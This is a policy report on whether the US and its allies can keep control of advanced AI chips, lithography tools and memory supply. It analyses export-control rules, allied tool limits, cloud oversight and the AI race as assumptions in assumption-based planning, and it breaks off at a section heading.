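# Sustained US Control of AI Chips and Chipmaking Tools as a Premise of Western AI Strategy

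## What the chokepoints are and how export rules use them

Most advanced AI runs on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them using machines and memory from a handful of firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Since October 2022, the US government has used that concentration to restrict which chips and chipmaking tools Chinese companies can buy, and so limit their compute, the computing power available for AI.

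Western AI strategy includes export controls on chips, allied limits on chipmaking tools, oversight of cloud computing, and plans to race to a lead in AI and keep it. All four rest on the premise that the United States and its allies will continue to control advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and will keep a lead in AI capability. Whether this premise is sound depends first on how the supply chain works and what US law can do with it.

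### From design to data centre

Analysts use the Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, as a unit of compute. An "H100 equivalent" is the compute that one H100 supplies. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as does the H200, which has more and faster memory. The Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) came next, followed by Rubin.

Nvidia's engineers lay out circuits with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the three firms that dominate chip design software. Design talent is fairly widespread. AMD sells competing accelerators, Google designs its own, and Huawei in China designs the Ascend line. Nvidia's main protection is CUDA, the programming platform it opened to developers in 2007, on which they have since built much of the world's AI software. A laboratory that moves to another chip has to rewrite and retune its code, and the effort is worthwhile only if enough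 others move too. That barrier is strong in an open market but weaker for a buyer who can no longer get Nvidia chips at all and has to switch anyway.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It hires Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC took a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share in 2025 was 69.9%, up from 64.4% in 2024, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

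Those percentages cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including power regulators for laptops, so they are a poor guide to who could produce an H100. Accelerators need TSMC's newer production lines, labelled 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre, and AI orders kept those lines full in the second quarter, according to the Taiwanese press report *研調：台積電第2季晶圓代工市占72.5%創新高穩居龍頭 擴大和三星差距* (UDN, 2026). The same caution applies to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Its revenue rose 20% that quarter and its share reached 5.4%, but UDN attributes the growth to laptop makers stocking up early, demand for memory chips and orders for the supporting chips in AI servers. The three largest Chinese foundries together held about 8.5%, down from a peak of about 9.7% in 2022, according to figures from Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, in UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026).

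Money alone is not enough to enter leading-edge fabrication. A factory costs more than $20 billion, and its owner then has to raise the yield, the fraction of working chips on each wafer, by running large volumes and correcting a very long sequence of process steps. Samsung has the money, decades of experience and access to the same lithography machines as TSMC, but its share of the foundry market fell from 9.4% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, and to 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026.

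Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with ASML in the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV). An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. It steers the light with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, because glass lenses would absorb it. ASML and its partners took about two decades to get from research to volume production, and a new competitor would have to match what the partners supply as well as build the machine. DUV machines can produce finer patterns up to a point by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and yields fewer working chips.

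The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Without HBM, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK hynix of South Korea took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (the total is 101% because of rounding). The order can change fast. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimates Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. Bernstein derived these figures from Korean export statistics, so they are rough.

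Joining the group of HBM makers is much harder than moving up within it. HBM makers stack eight or more memory chips, run vertical wires through them, and then have to pass each customer's qualification tests. Even SK hynix, the market leader, had trouble with the newest generation, HBM4. Kwon cites TrendForce's finding that problems with the timing of data signals delayed customers' approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter. A beginner should expect to lose more time than SK hynix did. China's candidate is CXMT, which held 9% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). That gives CXMT a real base to start from, but the figure covers all kinds of DRAM and doesn't show how much HBM CXMT makes.

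In packaging, the processor and its memory are joined into one unit. For the H100, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon with very dense wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. TSMC does most of this packaging for accelerators. ASE of Taiwan and the American firms Amkor and Intel offer alternatives. Packaging is less physically demanding than lithography, but one failed joint can ruin a finished processor and all the memory beside it, so customers are slow to trust a new packager.

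Finally, Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, along with Dell and Supermicro in the United States, build the chips into servers, with eight H100s to a box or 72 Blackwell chips to a rack. Too many companies can do this for anyone to deny it to China. Assembly still matters to the controls because from here on the chips travel through resellers and data centres in many countries, and their maker knows less and less about where they are.

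A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny others access to it. EUV lithography is the clearest case, followed closely by leading-edge fabrication and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging is a somewhat weaker chokepoint, chip design is one mainly because of the software it requires, and server assembly is not one. The strongest chokepoints are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which is awkward for Washington.

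### How a hub becomes an instrument of the state

The standard account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman. They observe that businesses seeking efficiency build global networks that run through a few hubs, which become entrenched as new users join the hubs that others already use. No government planned these networks, but a government with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards can observe everyone. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

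To exploit a network hub, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over it, and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The article's two cases, SWIFT and the internet, differ on this point. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carried more than 6.5 billion messages between banks in 2016 for some 11,000 institutions. The United States and its European allies could use it both to monitor others and to exclude them, as long as they all agreed. On the internet, Washington could collect information without anyone's consent because so much of the traffic and so many of the large companies fell under its jurisdiction, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

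Chips fit this account with some adjustment. Farrell and Newman discuss supply chains only in passing, and chipmaking is concentrated for a different reason. Banks use SWIFT because other banks do, while chipmakers buy EUV machines from ASML because nobody else makes them. A rival to SWIFT would have to persuade thousands of banks to switch together, whereas a single working Chinese EUV machine would greatly weaken ASML's hold over China. Farrell and Newman expect networks to resist disruption in the short to medium term but allow that they may change in the longer run. One of their historical examples is Britain's dominance of submarine telegraph cables before the First World War, which Germany responded to by trying to develop wireless.

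Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives. The chip controls were first meant to deny access, not to gain leverage. Denial is harder to sustain because it has to hold year after year while the other side spends money to get around it, whereas leverage has served its purpose once the other side concedes.

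### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the export rules. Its basic tool is the licence, which permits a particular export. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Each controlled item has a number on a control list, with accelerators under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. The Bureau also announces how it will judge applications. A "presumption of denial" means it will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

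The Entity List restricts exports according to who the buyer is. It names foreign companies and institutions that the US government regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy, and anyone shipping to them needs a licence even for goods that other customers can buy without one. The Bureau added Huawei in May 2019.

Neither tool would do much about a chip that a Taiwanese firm makes in Taiwan and sells in China. For such chips the Bureau relies on the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology. An item can fall under US rules if its maker used certain American software or technology, or if essential equipment in the plant is itself a product of American technology. This applies even if the item has never been in the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses equipment from the American companies Applied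 Materials, Lam Research or KLA, and almost every chip designer uses American design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly all leading-edge production.

The rule's first large test came in 2020, when the Bureau extended it to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei. TSMC, which had been manufacturing Huawei's most advanced processors, stopped supplying it that September. Refusing would have put TSMC's own access to American tools, spare parts and engineers at risk. The Bureau later wrote a version of the rule for advanced computing chips in general. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that the Bureau has kept that version's worldwide scope. The legal reach has a political limit, though, because restrictions on ASML's own machines depend heavily on Dutch cooperation.

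### Measuring a chip

A rule that named products would be out of date as soon as Nvidia renamed one, so the Bureau uses a number, total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. The National Law Review (2026) gives the formula in its official form, as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps times the bit length; the doubling is there because each step contains one multiplication and one addition. For the H100:

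989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800

The formula includes bit length because a chip can trade precision for speed. The H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same at either length. When TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

The figures below are approximate. TPP values come from The National Law Review, and the last column divides them by the H100's.

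| Hardware | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 164 |

TPP measures only arithmetic performance, so the H200 has the same score as the H100 even though its better memory makes it noticeably faster at running large models.

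### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau released the rule that set the present policy. It required a licence to send China any chip that scored 4,800 or more on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's best seller at the time, the A100, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The rule also covered computers containing such chips, supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips in China.

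Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. The A800 and H800, which it made for the Chinese market, were legal to sell because their links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, and the chips kept most of their arithmetic speed.

The October 2023 rule dropped the test on communication speed. Its strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. (The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19.) The density test is meant to stop buyers from assembling many small, efficient chips into the equivalent of a large one. A second category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters could ship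 some of these to China after notifying the Bureau in advance.

The 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November, widened the thresholds for control and extended licence requirements to dozens more countries. Sellers also needed a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere if they were for a company headquartered in China or Macau. Officials described the purpose as closing loopholes and restricting Beijing's ability to buy and manufacture high-end chips critical for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

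The main changes since then:

- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on HBM and on more chipmaking equipment, with new foreign direct product rules to match.
- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with easier terms for countries and companies that accepted security conditions, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes.
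- January 2025: the Foundry Due Diligence Rule told foundries to presume that advanced chips from unapproved designers are controlled accelerators.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: the Affiliates Rule extended controls on listed companies to their affiliates; the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended it until 9 November 2026.
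- January 2026: the Bureau moved applications to sell H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- May 2026: guidance confirmed that the licence requirement follows a company's headquarters wherever its data centres are, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains.
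- November 2026: a new rule restricted remote access, the use over a network of chips in someone else's data centre, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### A method for testing what a plan takes for granted

The premise is a belief about the future, and planners have a method for handling those. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when forecasts built on existing trends had stopped being much use. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current plans. The method has five steps:

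1. Find the assumptions that matter most, those whose failure would force a significant change of plan. James Dewar later renamed these load-bearing assumptions.
2. Ask which of them are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event within the planning period would break them.
3. Define signposts, observable events or thresholds that show an assumption weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true.
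5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The last three steps need the first two but can follow in any order.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which grew out of this work, illustrates the steps with a plan for dinner for two on a restaurant's patio. Two of its assumptions are that the weather will be good and that the car will start. A morning forecast of rain is a signpost. Taking an unreliable car to the garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedge.

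Dewar also gives a military example close to this report's subject. In 1987 his team found that proposed doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The planners had good grounds for the assumption, but they still rewrote the doctrine to deal openly with the importance of keeping the lead. Dewar adds that the assumption later became more secure. Planners can therefore call an assumption load-bearing and vulnerable without predicting that it will fail. Dewar worries that when everyone in an organisation accepts an assumption, it becomes routine and nobody thinks to check it.

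The third step may be the hardest to apply to chips. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not come from a deliberate attempt to mislead. Chinese chipmakers have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and to hide it from American regulators, and American companies that want to sell in China gain from making Chinese rivals look strong. By that standard, a press release announcing a new Chinese accelerator is weak evidence. Independent engineers provide much better evidence when they buy the chip, cut it open and identify who made the processor and the memory.

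## How four policy instruments depend on the same premise

Assumption-based planning works back from a plan to the assumptions behind it. For chip export controls, allied limits on chipmaking tools, cloud oversight and AI racing, that means writing out the steps between a government's order and the result it wants. Some of those steps would fail if the United States and its allies lost control of chips and tools or lost their lead in AI. Officials and company executives have stated several of these assumptions in writing.

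### Chip export controls

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser explained the thinking behind it. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology summit that the government used to work on a "sliding scale", content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. That was no longer enough. For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". (Logic chips do the calculating, and accelerators are one kind.)

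He meant a lead in chips. He said little about AI, which he listed beside microelectronics and quantum computing. He named China only in passing, when discussing scientific talent and where companies that take federal chip subsidies may invest, though it was evidently the "competitor that is determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". His evidence that export controls can wear an adversary down came from Russia, whose army, he said, had resorted to chips from dishwashers. Russia is an easy case because it has no sizeable chip industry to fall back on, whereas China has the chipmaker SMIC.

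Under the sliding scale, the United States kept its lead as long as American companies kept improving, and officials could raise the limit as products got better. The 2022 rule set a fixed threshold instead. Nvidia's A100 was just above it, the H100 is at 3.3 times the threshold, and the B300 is at more than 11 times, so each generation widened the gap between what a Chinese company could lawfully buy and what everyone else could. But a fixed threshold also gives Chinese engineers a fixed target, and smugglers can charge more as the gap grows. The Bureau of Industry and Security reopened the question of where to set the threshold in January 2026, when it agreed to consider sales of H200-class chips case by case.

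The route from a refused licence to weaker Chinese AI has five steps:

1. The Bureau refuses the licence, and Nvidia and other sellers obey.
2. The chips don't reach China through a third country instead.
3. Chinese factories can't make enough good substitutes.
4. Chinese laboratories therefore have much less compute than American ones.
5. With less compute they build weaker models, or build the same models later.

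The fourth step is arithmetic. Each of the others needs some part of the premise to hold.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has defended the last step more often than anyone else in the industry. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek came close to American models in some respects and at lower cost, which looked to many people like proof that step five was false. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had instead become "even more existentially important". He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that DeepSeek's ability to keep making near-frontier models would depend on how many chips it could get. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and to the tools that make them the "single most significant, controllable factor"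 that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. The word "controllable" matters because China also has engineers, data and electricity, which Washington cannot withhold.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it competes with Chinese companies whose models often cost much less. Amodei may still be right about compute, but this interest is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell AI models.

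### Allied limits on chipmaking tools

Limits on chipmaking tools protect the third step and are meant to keep China's output of accelerators small. If Chinese factories could buy every machine they wanted, they would eventually make their own accelerators, and refusing to sell China Nvidia's would achieve little. A factory that has to rely on repeated DUV exposures makes fewer working accelerators per wafer.

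Blocking ASML's sales to China takes effect slowly. A machine that ASML doesn't deliver this year would have produced wafers for a decade or more, so the loss to China grows with time. Machines that Chinese factories already own keep running, provided somebody maintains them. If the Dutch government allowed the sales again, ASML would need time to build and install the machines, and the Chinese factories would need more time to raise their yields. The damage to the premise of sustained US control might therefore not show in chip counts for years.

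Washington has the least control over allied restrictions on chipmaking tools, because the lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 both countries have also required licences for some older kinds of advanced equipment. Sullivan made alliances one of the four pillars of his strategy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept that aim but took a harder line. It recommended pressing allies to match American controls, and using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against those that sell what American companies may not. It also recommended controls on the components of chipmaking machines, which an allied ban on whole machines does not cover.

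### Oversight through cloud providers

An export licence controls where a chip goes but not who uses it, because a laboratory in China can train a model remotely on chips in Malaysia. Cloud oversight is meant to address this by having the company that owns the data centre check who its customers are, report to the government any that rent thousands of chips for weeks, and turn away those that US rules bar.

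In one respect, control over cloud access is better than a ban on sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time during the contract, while a seller loses its power over a chip on delivery. Cloud oversight also provides information through what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, the ability to watch what passes through a hub. A ban on sales uses only the chokepoint effect, the ability to deny access. The two effects can conflict, because a customer whom a provider turns away may go somewhere the government can't see.

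The last step in this chain is that a refused customer has nowhere else to go. But that customer could rent smuggled chips from an operator that ignores US rules, or rent Chinese chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* treats the rental of America's best chips in Southeast Asian data centres as one of the hardest loopholes to close, especially since Trump's tariffs alienated governments in the region. The same article reports that Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer. If Huawei can build enough such centres, customers in many countries will be able to rent Chinese chips instead.

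The most ambitious attempt to close off these exits was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington policy institute, the rule capped compute exports to most countries. Its security conditions would have steered the largest data centres towards operators that the Bureau could hold to account, so it was cloud policy as well as chip policy. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it had taken full effect. CNAS thought it had still shown other governments that Washington was willing and able to control access to compute. The withdrawal presumably also showed them that such controls can be reversed.

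### Racing to a lead

Racing is a decision to help American companies build AI faster than Chinese ones, and no single order established it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links its rise under Biden to concern about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some people in Washington believed that the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance. If they were right, a lead of a few months at the right moment could be enough to secure that dominance.

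Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) sets out the steps from chips to dominance more clearly, dividing the race into compute, models and applications. It estimates that America has about ten times China's compute and that this gives it a lead of one to two years in models. In applications, such as factories, robots and weapons, the essay gives China the better chance. An American advantage in chips therefore leads to dominance only if it produces a lead in models and that lead carries over to applications, and the second step is the weaker one.

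The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) states the premise from the American side. It says that to "retain its lead in AI", the country "must continue developing the world's most sophisticated AI semiconductors" and the most advanced computing infrastructure. The sections on promoting and protecting American AI mention "competitors" and "foreign states" without naming China. They cover visas, power lines, permits and protection against spies but contain no export controls, so the aim was to keep the lead by building. The White House's summary of the memorandum states the underlying belief more simply, saying that advanced AI systems require "large volumes of advanced chips".

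Biden's officials did not think the lead was safe, and they ordered the intelligence agencies to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors might disrupt them. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, warned against taking American strengths for granted and noted that other critical industries had moved offshore for lack of public support. In Dewar's terms, she was treating the assumption as load-bearing and vulnerable.

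Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 had the tagline "Winning the Race" on its cover, and that national security experts were irritated because the same administration had just decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. The plan recommends denying advanced compute to adversaries and using chips' location features to check that the chips stay out of countries of concern. According to Reuters reporting in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Trump's view is that "whoever wins AI wins". That view is compatible with selling older chips if American companies stay ahead mainly by building more.

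Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) combines all this into one plan, which he calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its advantage to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. The passage refers to adversaries in general. Amodei adds that the advantage might be only temporary. His version is therefore less demanding than Sullivan's, because the premise has to hold only until the coalition has used its advantage.

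By September 2026 he wanted the lead for another reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies slow down so that safety work could catch up, and claimed they could do so without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". According to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*, companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects will pull ahead.

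The essay also covers China and chips in more detail than the official texts do. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. These measures cover the other three instruments. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a Russian state outlet's copy of a hostile Chinese article, quotes his forecast that they could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

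His third step, a global agreement, can't work without Beijing. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his concession that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman called the essay's warnings "fearmongering". The essay's plan depends on an American lead persuading Beijing to negotiate, but the lead might instead keep Beijing away from talks.

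ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to improve the next one. If each day of waiting shortened the lead by a day, one such wait would use up roughly 30 to 50 per cent of it. The ChinaTalk article argues that the actual loss would be smaller, because Chinese laboratories learn from American releases and would slow down too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligent AI safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the lead allows, and therefore wants an international agreement. Both articles compare the length of a slowdown with the length of the lead, which depends partly on chips.

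### A company's promise to pause

The premise also affects a company's own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that a new version had dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

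Strong chip controls can't bring about a pause on their own, because the competitor could be American. If Anthropic were two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory but level with OpenAI, the condition for pausing would still not be met. The failure of the controls could prevent a pause, though, because if a single Chinese laboratory caught up, Anthropic would have a reason to carry on even if all its American rivals had agreed to stop.

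Shorter delays may be possible without much of a lead. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes two that Anthropic announced in November 2026: a 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next, and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Six weeks is about a fifth of the lead that ChinaTalk estimates. In the essay announcing these delays, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. As worded, that promise doesn't depend on having a lead, and it isn't obvious how it fits with the February policy.

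### Five conditions

"Control of chips, tools and a lead" is too broad to test in one go. The steps above yield five narrower conditions:

- Supply: China cannot make enough good AI chips of its own. "Enough" here means enough to close most of the gap in compute with American laboratories, so one impressive Huawei chip doesn't break the condition, while a very large number of mediocre ones might.
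- Alliance: the countries that make chipmaking tools, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, keep their limits on sales to China.
- Tracking: chips stay where their makers sold them. Some will always leak. The condition fails when leaked chips make up a large part of China's compute.
- Conversion: more compute gives a lead in capability.
- Resolve: Washington keeps its own rules when they become expensive.

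Conversion is the least well defined. Bauschard asks what a lead consists of, since one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He would count only a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other. That is a sensible test, and benchmark rankings don't show whether a lead meets it.

The conditions also affect one another. The supply condition holds largely because allies have limits on tools, and they have those limits largely because of American pressure. Counting indirect effects would make every instrument depend on every condition, so the table below includes only direct ones. "Needs" means the instrument could no longer do most of its job if the condition failed. "Benefits" means it would do the job less well, or the job would matter less.

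| Instrument | Supply | Alliance | Tracking | Conversion | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Needs | Benefits | Needs | Needs | Needs |
| Allied limits on tools | Needs | Needs | Benefits | Benefits | Needs |
| Cloud oversight | Needs | Benefits | Needs | Benefits | Needs |
| Racing to a lead | Needs | Benefits | Benefits | Needs | Benefits |

All four instruments assume that China can't make enough good chips of its own. If it could, export controls would lose Nvidia its Chinese customers without doing those customers much harm. Limits on chipmaking tools are meant to restrict China's supply, but they work only if Chinese toolmakers can't copy the machines that ASML withholds. A cloud provider's refusal would matter little to a customer who could rent Huawei chips instead. Racing is the hardest of the four to judge, because American companies might stay ahead of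 a well-supplied China by outspending it. But they would have to do so every year, and they couldn't plan to use a lead that might be gone by the next budget. The evidence for now looks favourable to Washington. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total compute at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026.

**Alliance.** Only the limits on tools need the alliance directly, and without it they would shrink to a ban on American equipment. The other three instruments benefit because allied limits keep China's supply of chips down. They rely more directly on Taiwan and South Korea for chips and memory, and on the countries that host large data centres for cloud oversight. Washington can strain all these relationships by being strict. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how in June 2026 the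 Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could offer its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The Dutch government has reason to consider this when deciding how far to follow Washington on ASML.

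**Tracking.** Export controls depend on chips staying where they were sold, because a ban that buyers can evade through a middleman only raises the price. Cloud oversight also depends on this, because providers can check customers only on the chips they run themselves. Limits on chipmaking tools would still work if tracking failed, because SMIC wouldn't learn how to make accelerators from smuggled ones, though China would gain less from having its own chip factories. Smuggling helps Chinese laboratories catch up but doesn't slow American ones, so the race continues with a shorter American lead.

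The four instruments depend to different degrees on the premise that compute gives an advantage in AI. The chip rules single out accelerators, which are used mainly for AI, so they lose most of their point if the premise is false. Fewer chips would still limit how many people Chinese companies could serve, but that is a much smaller gain than Sullivan or Amodei had in mind. Racing through compute clearly needs the premise. Limits on chipmaking tools benefit from it but don't require it, because advanced chips also go into weapons, phones and telecoms equipment, and Sullivan wanted a lead in chips for reasons well beyond AI. Cloud oversight needs only the weaker premise that dangerous work takes a conspicuous amount of compute, since a provider can notice a very large training run without knowing which country is ahead.

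Export controls work only as long as the Commerce Department is willing to enforce them. Cloud providers earn money from the customers they would have to refuse, and few companies give up revenue unprompted. Chhabra told the senators that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that refused to serve majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world.

Of the instruments in the table, limits on tools are the hardest to judge. If Washington let American toolmakers sell freely to China, ASML could still withhold its EUV machines, and that alone would hurt Chinese chipmakers. But Dutch and Japanese companies give up sales on the understanding that their American rivals do the same, and American companies make much of the other equipment an advanced factory needs.

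The administration's version of racing benefits from resolve but doesn't need it, since officials can sell China some older chips and still expect American companies to build faster. Amodei's version does need it, because he wants a lead large enough to use some of it for safety, and each chip sold to China shrinks that lead.

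## The case for keeping and tightening control

Supporters of tighter controls accept that Washington could lose its hold on advanced chips, but they think this would happen mainly because it relaxed its own controls. They include Chris McGuire, who served on Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations; Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; researchers at CNAS; senior members of both parties in Congress; and Dario Amodei. In late 2026 Congress was considering four bills that would put much of what they argue for into law.

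### From scarce chips to a lasting lead

Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that compute is the ingredient of AI that governments can most easily control, much as Chhabra told the Senate. An engineer can memorize an algorithm and take it abroad, but accelerators are physical objects that a few companies make and can count.

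Brown ranks China's sources of compute by how much leverage Washington has over them. Washington has the most over chips that China rents, less over chips exported to China, and very little over chips made in Chinese factories with Chinese equipment. Brown therefore worries most about China's own production and the lithography machines that limit it.

So far that production is small. Aqib Zakaria, who co-hosted the discussion, puts China's stock of domestic chips at about a million H100 equivalents, with almost another million rented in Southeast Asia, against upwards of thirty million in the United States. He calls everyone's numbers hazy, but even his co-host's worst case leaves a tenfold American advantage. Pottinger told a House committee that the shortage was the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI, according to Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters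 the Chip Wars*. Some Chinese researchers agree. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and named the compute deficit as the main reason. (He works for a company that wants more chips, so he has some interest in stressing the shortage.)

Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek explained why a lead of only a year or two could matter. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips to build and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems at first. Because those systems could help build better ones, he thought a temporary lead might become durable. The strongest version of the case depends on that last step, which he offered as a possibility.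 Without it, the controls only delay China. Brown values the delay anyway, because governments would have longer to adjust to powerful AI if the American advantage lasted into the 2030s.

### Leaks as failures of enforcement

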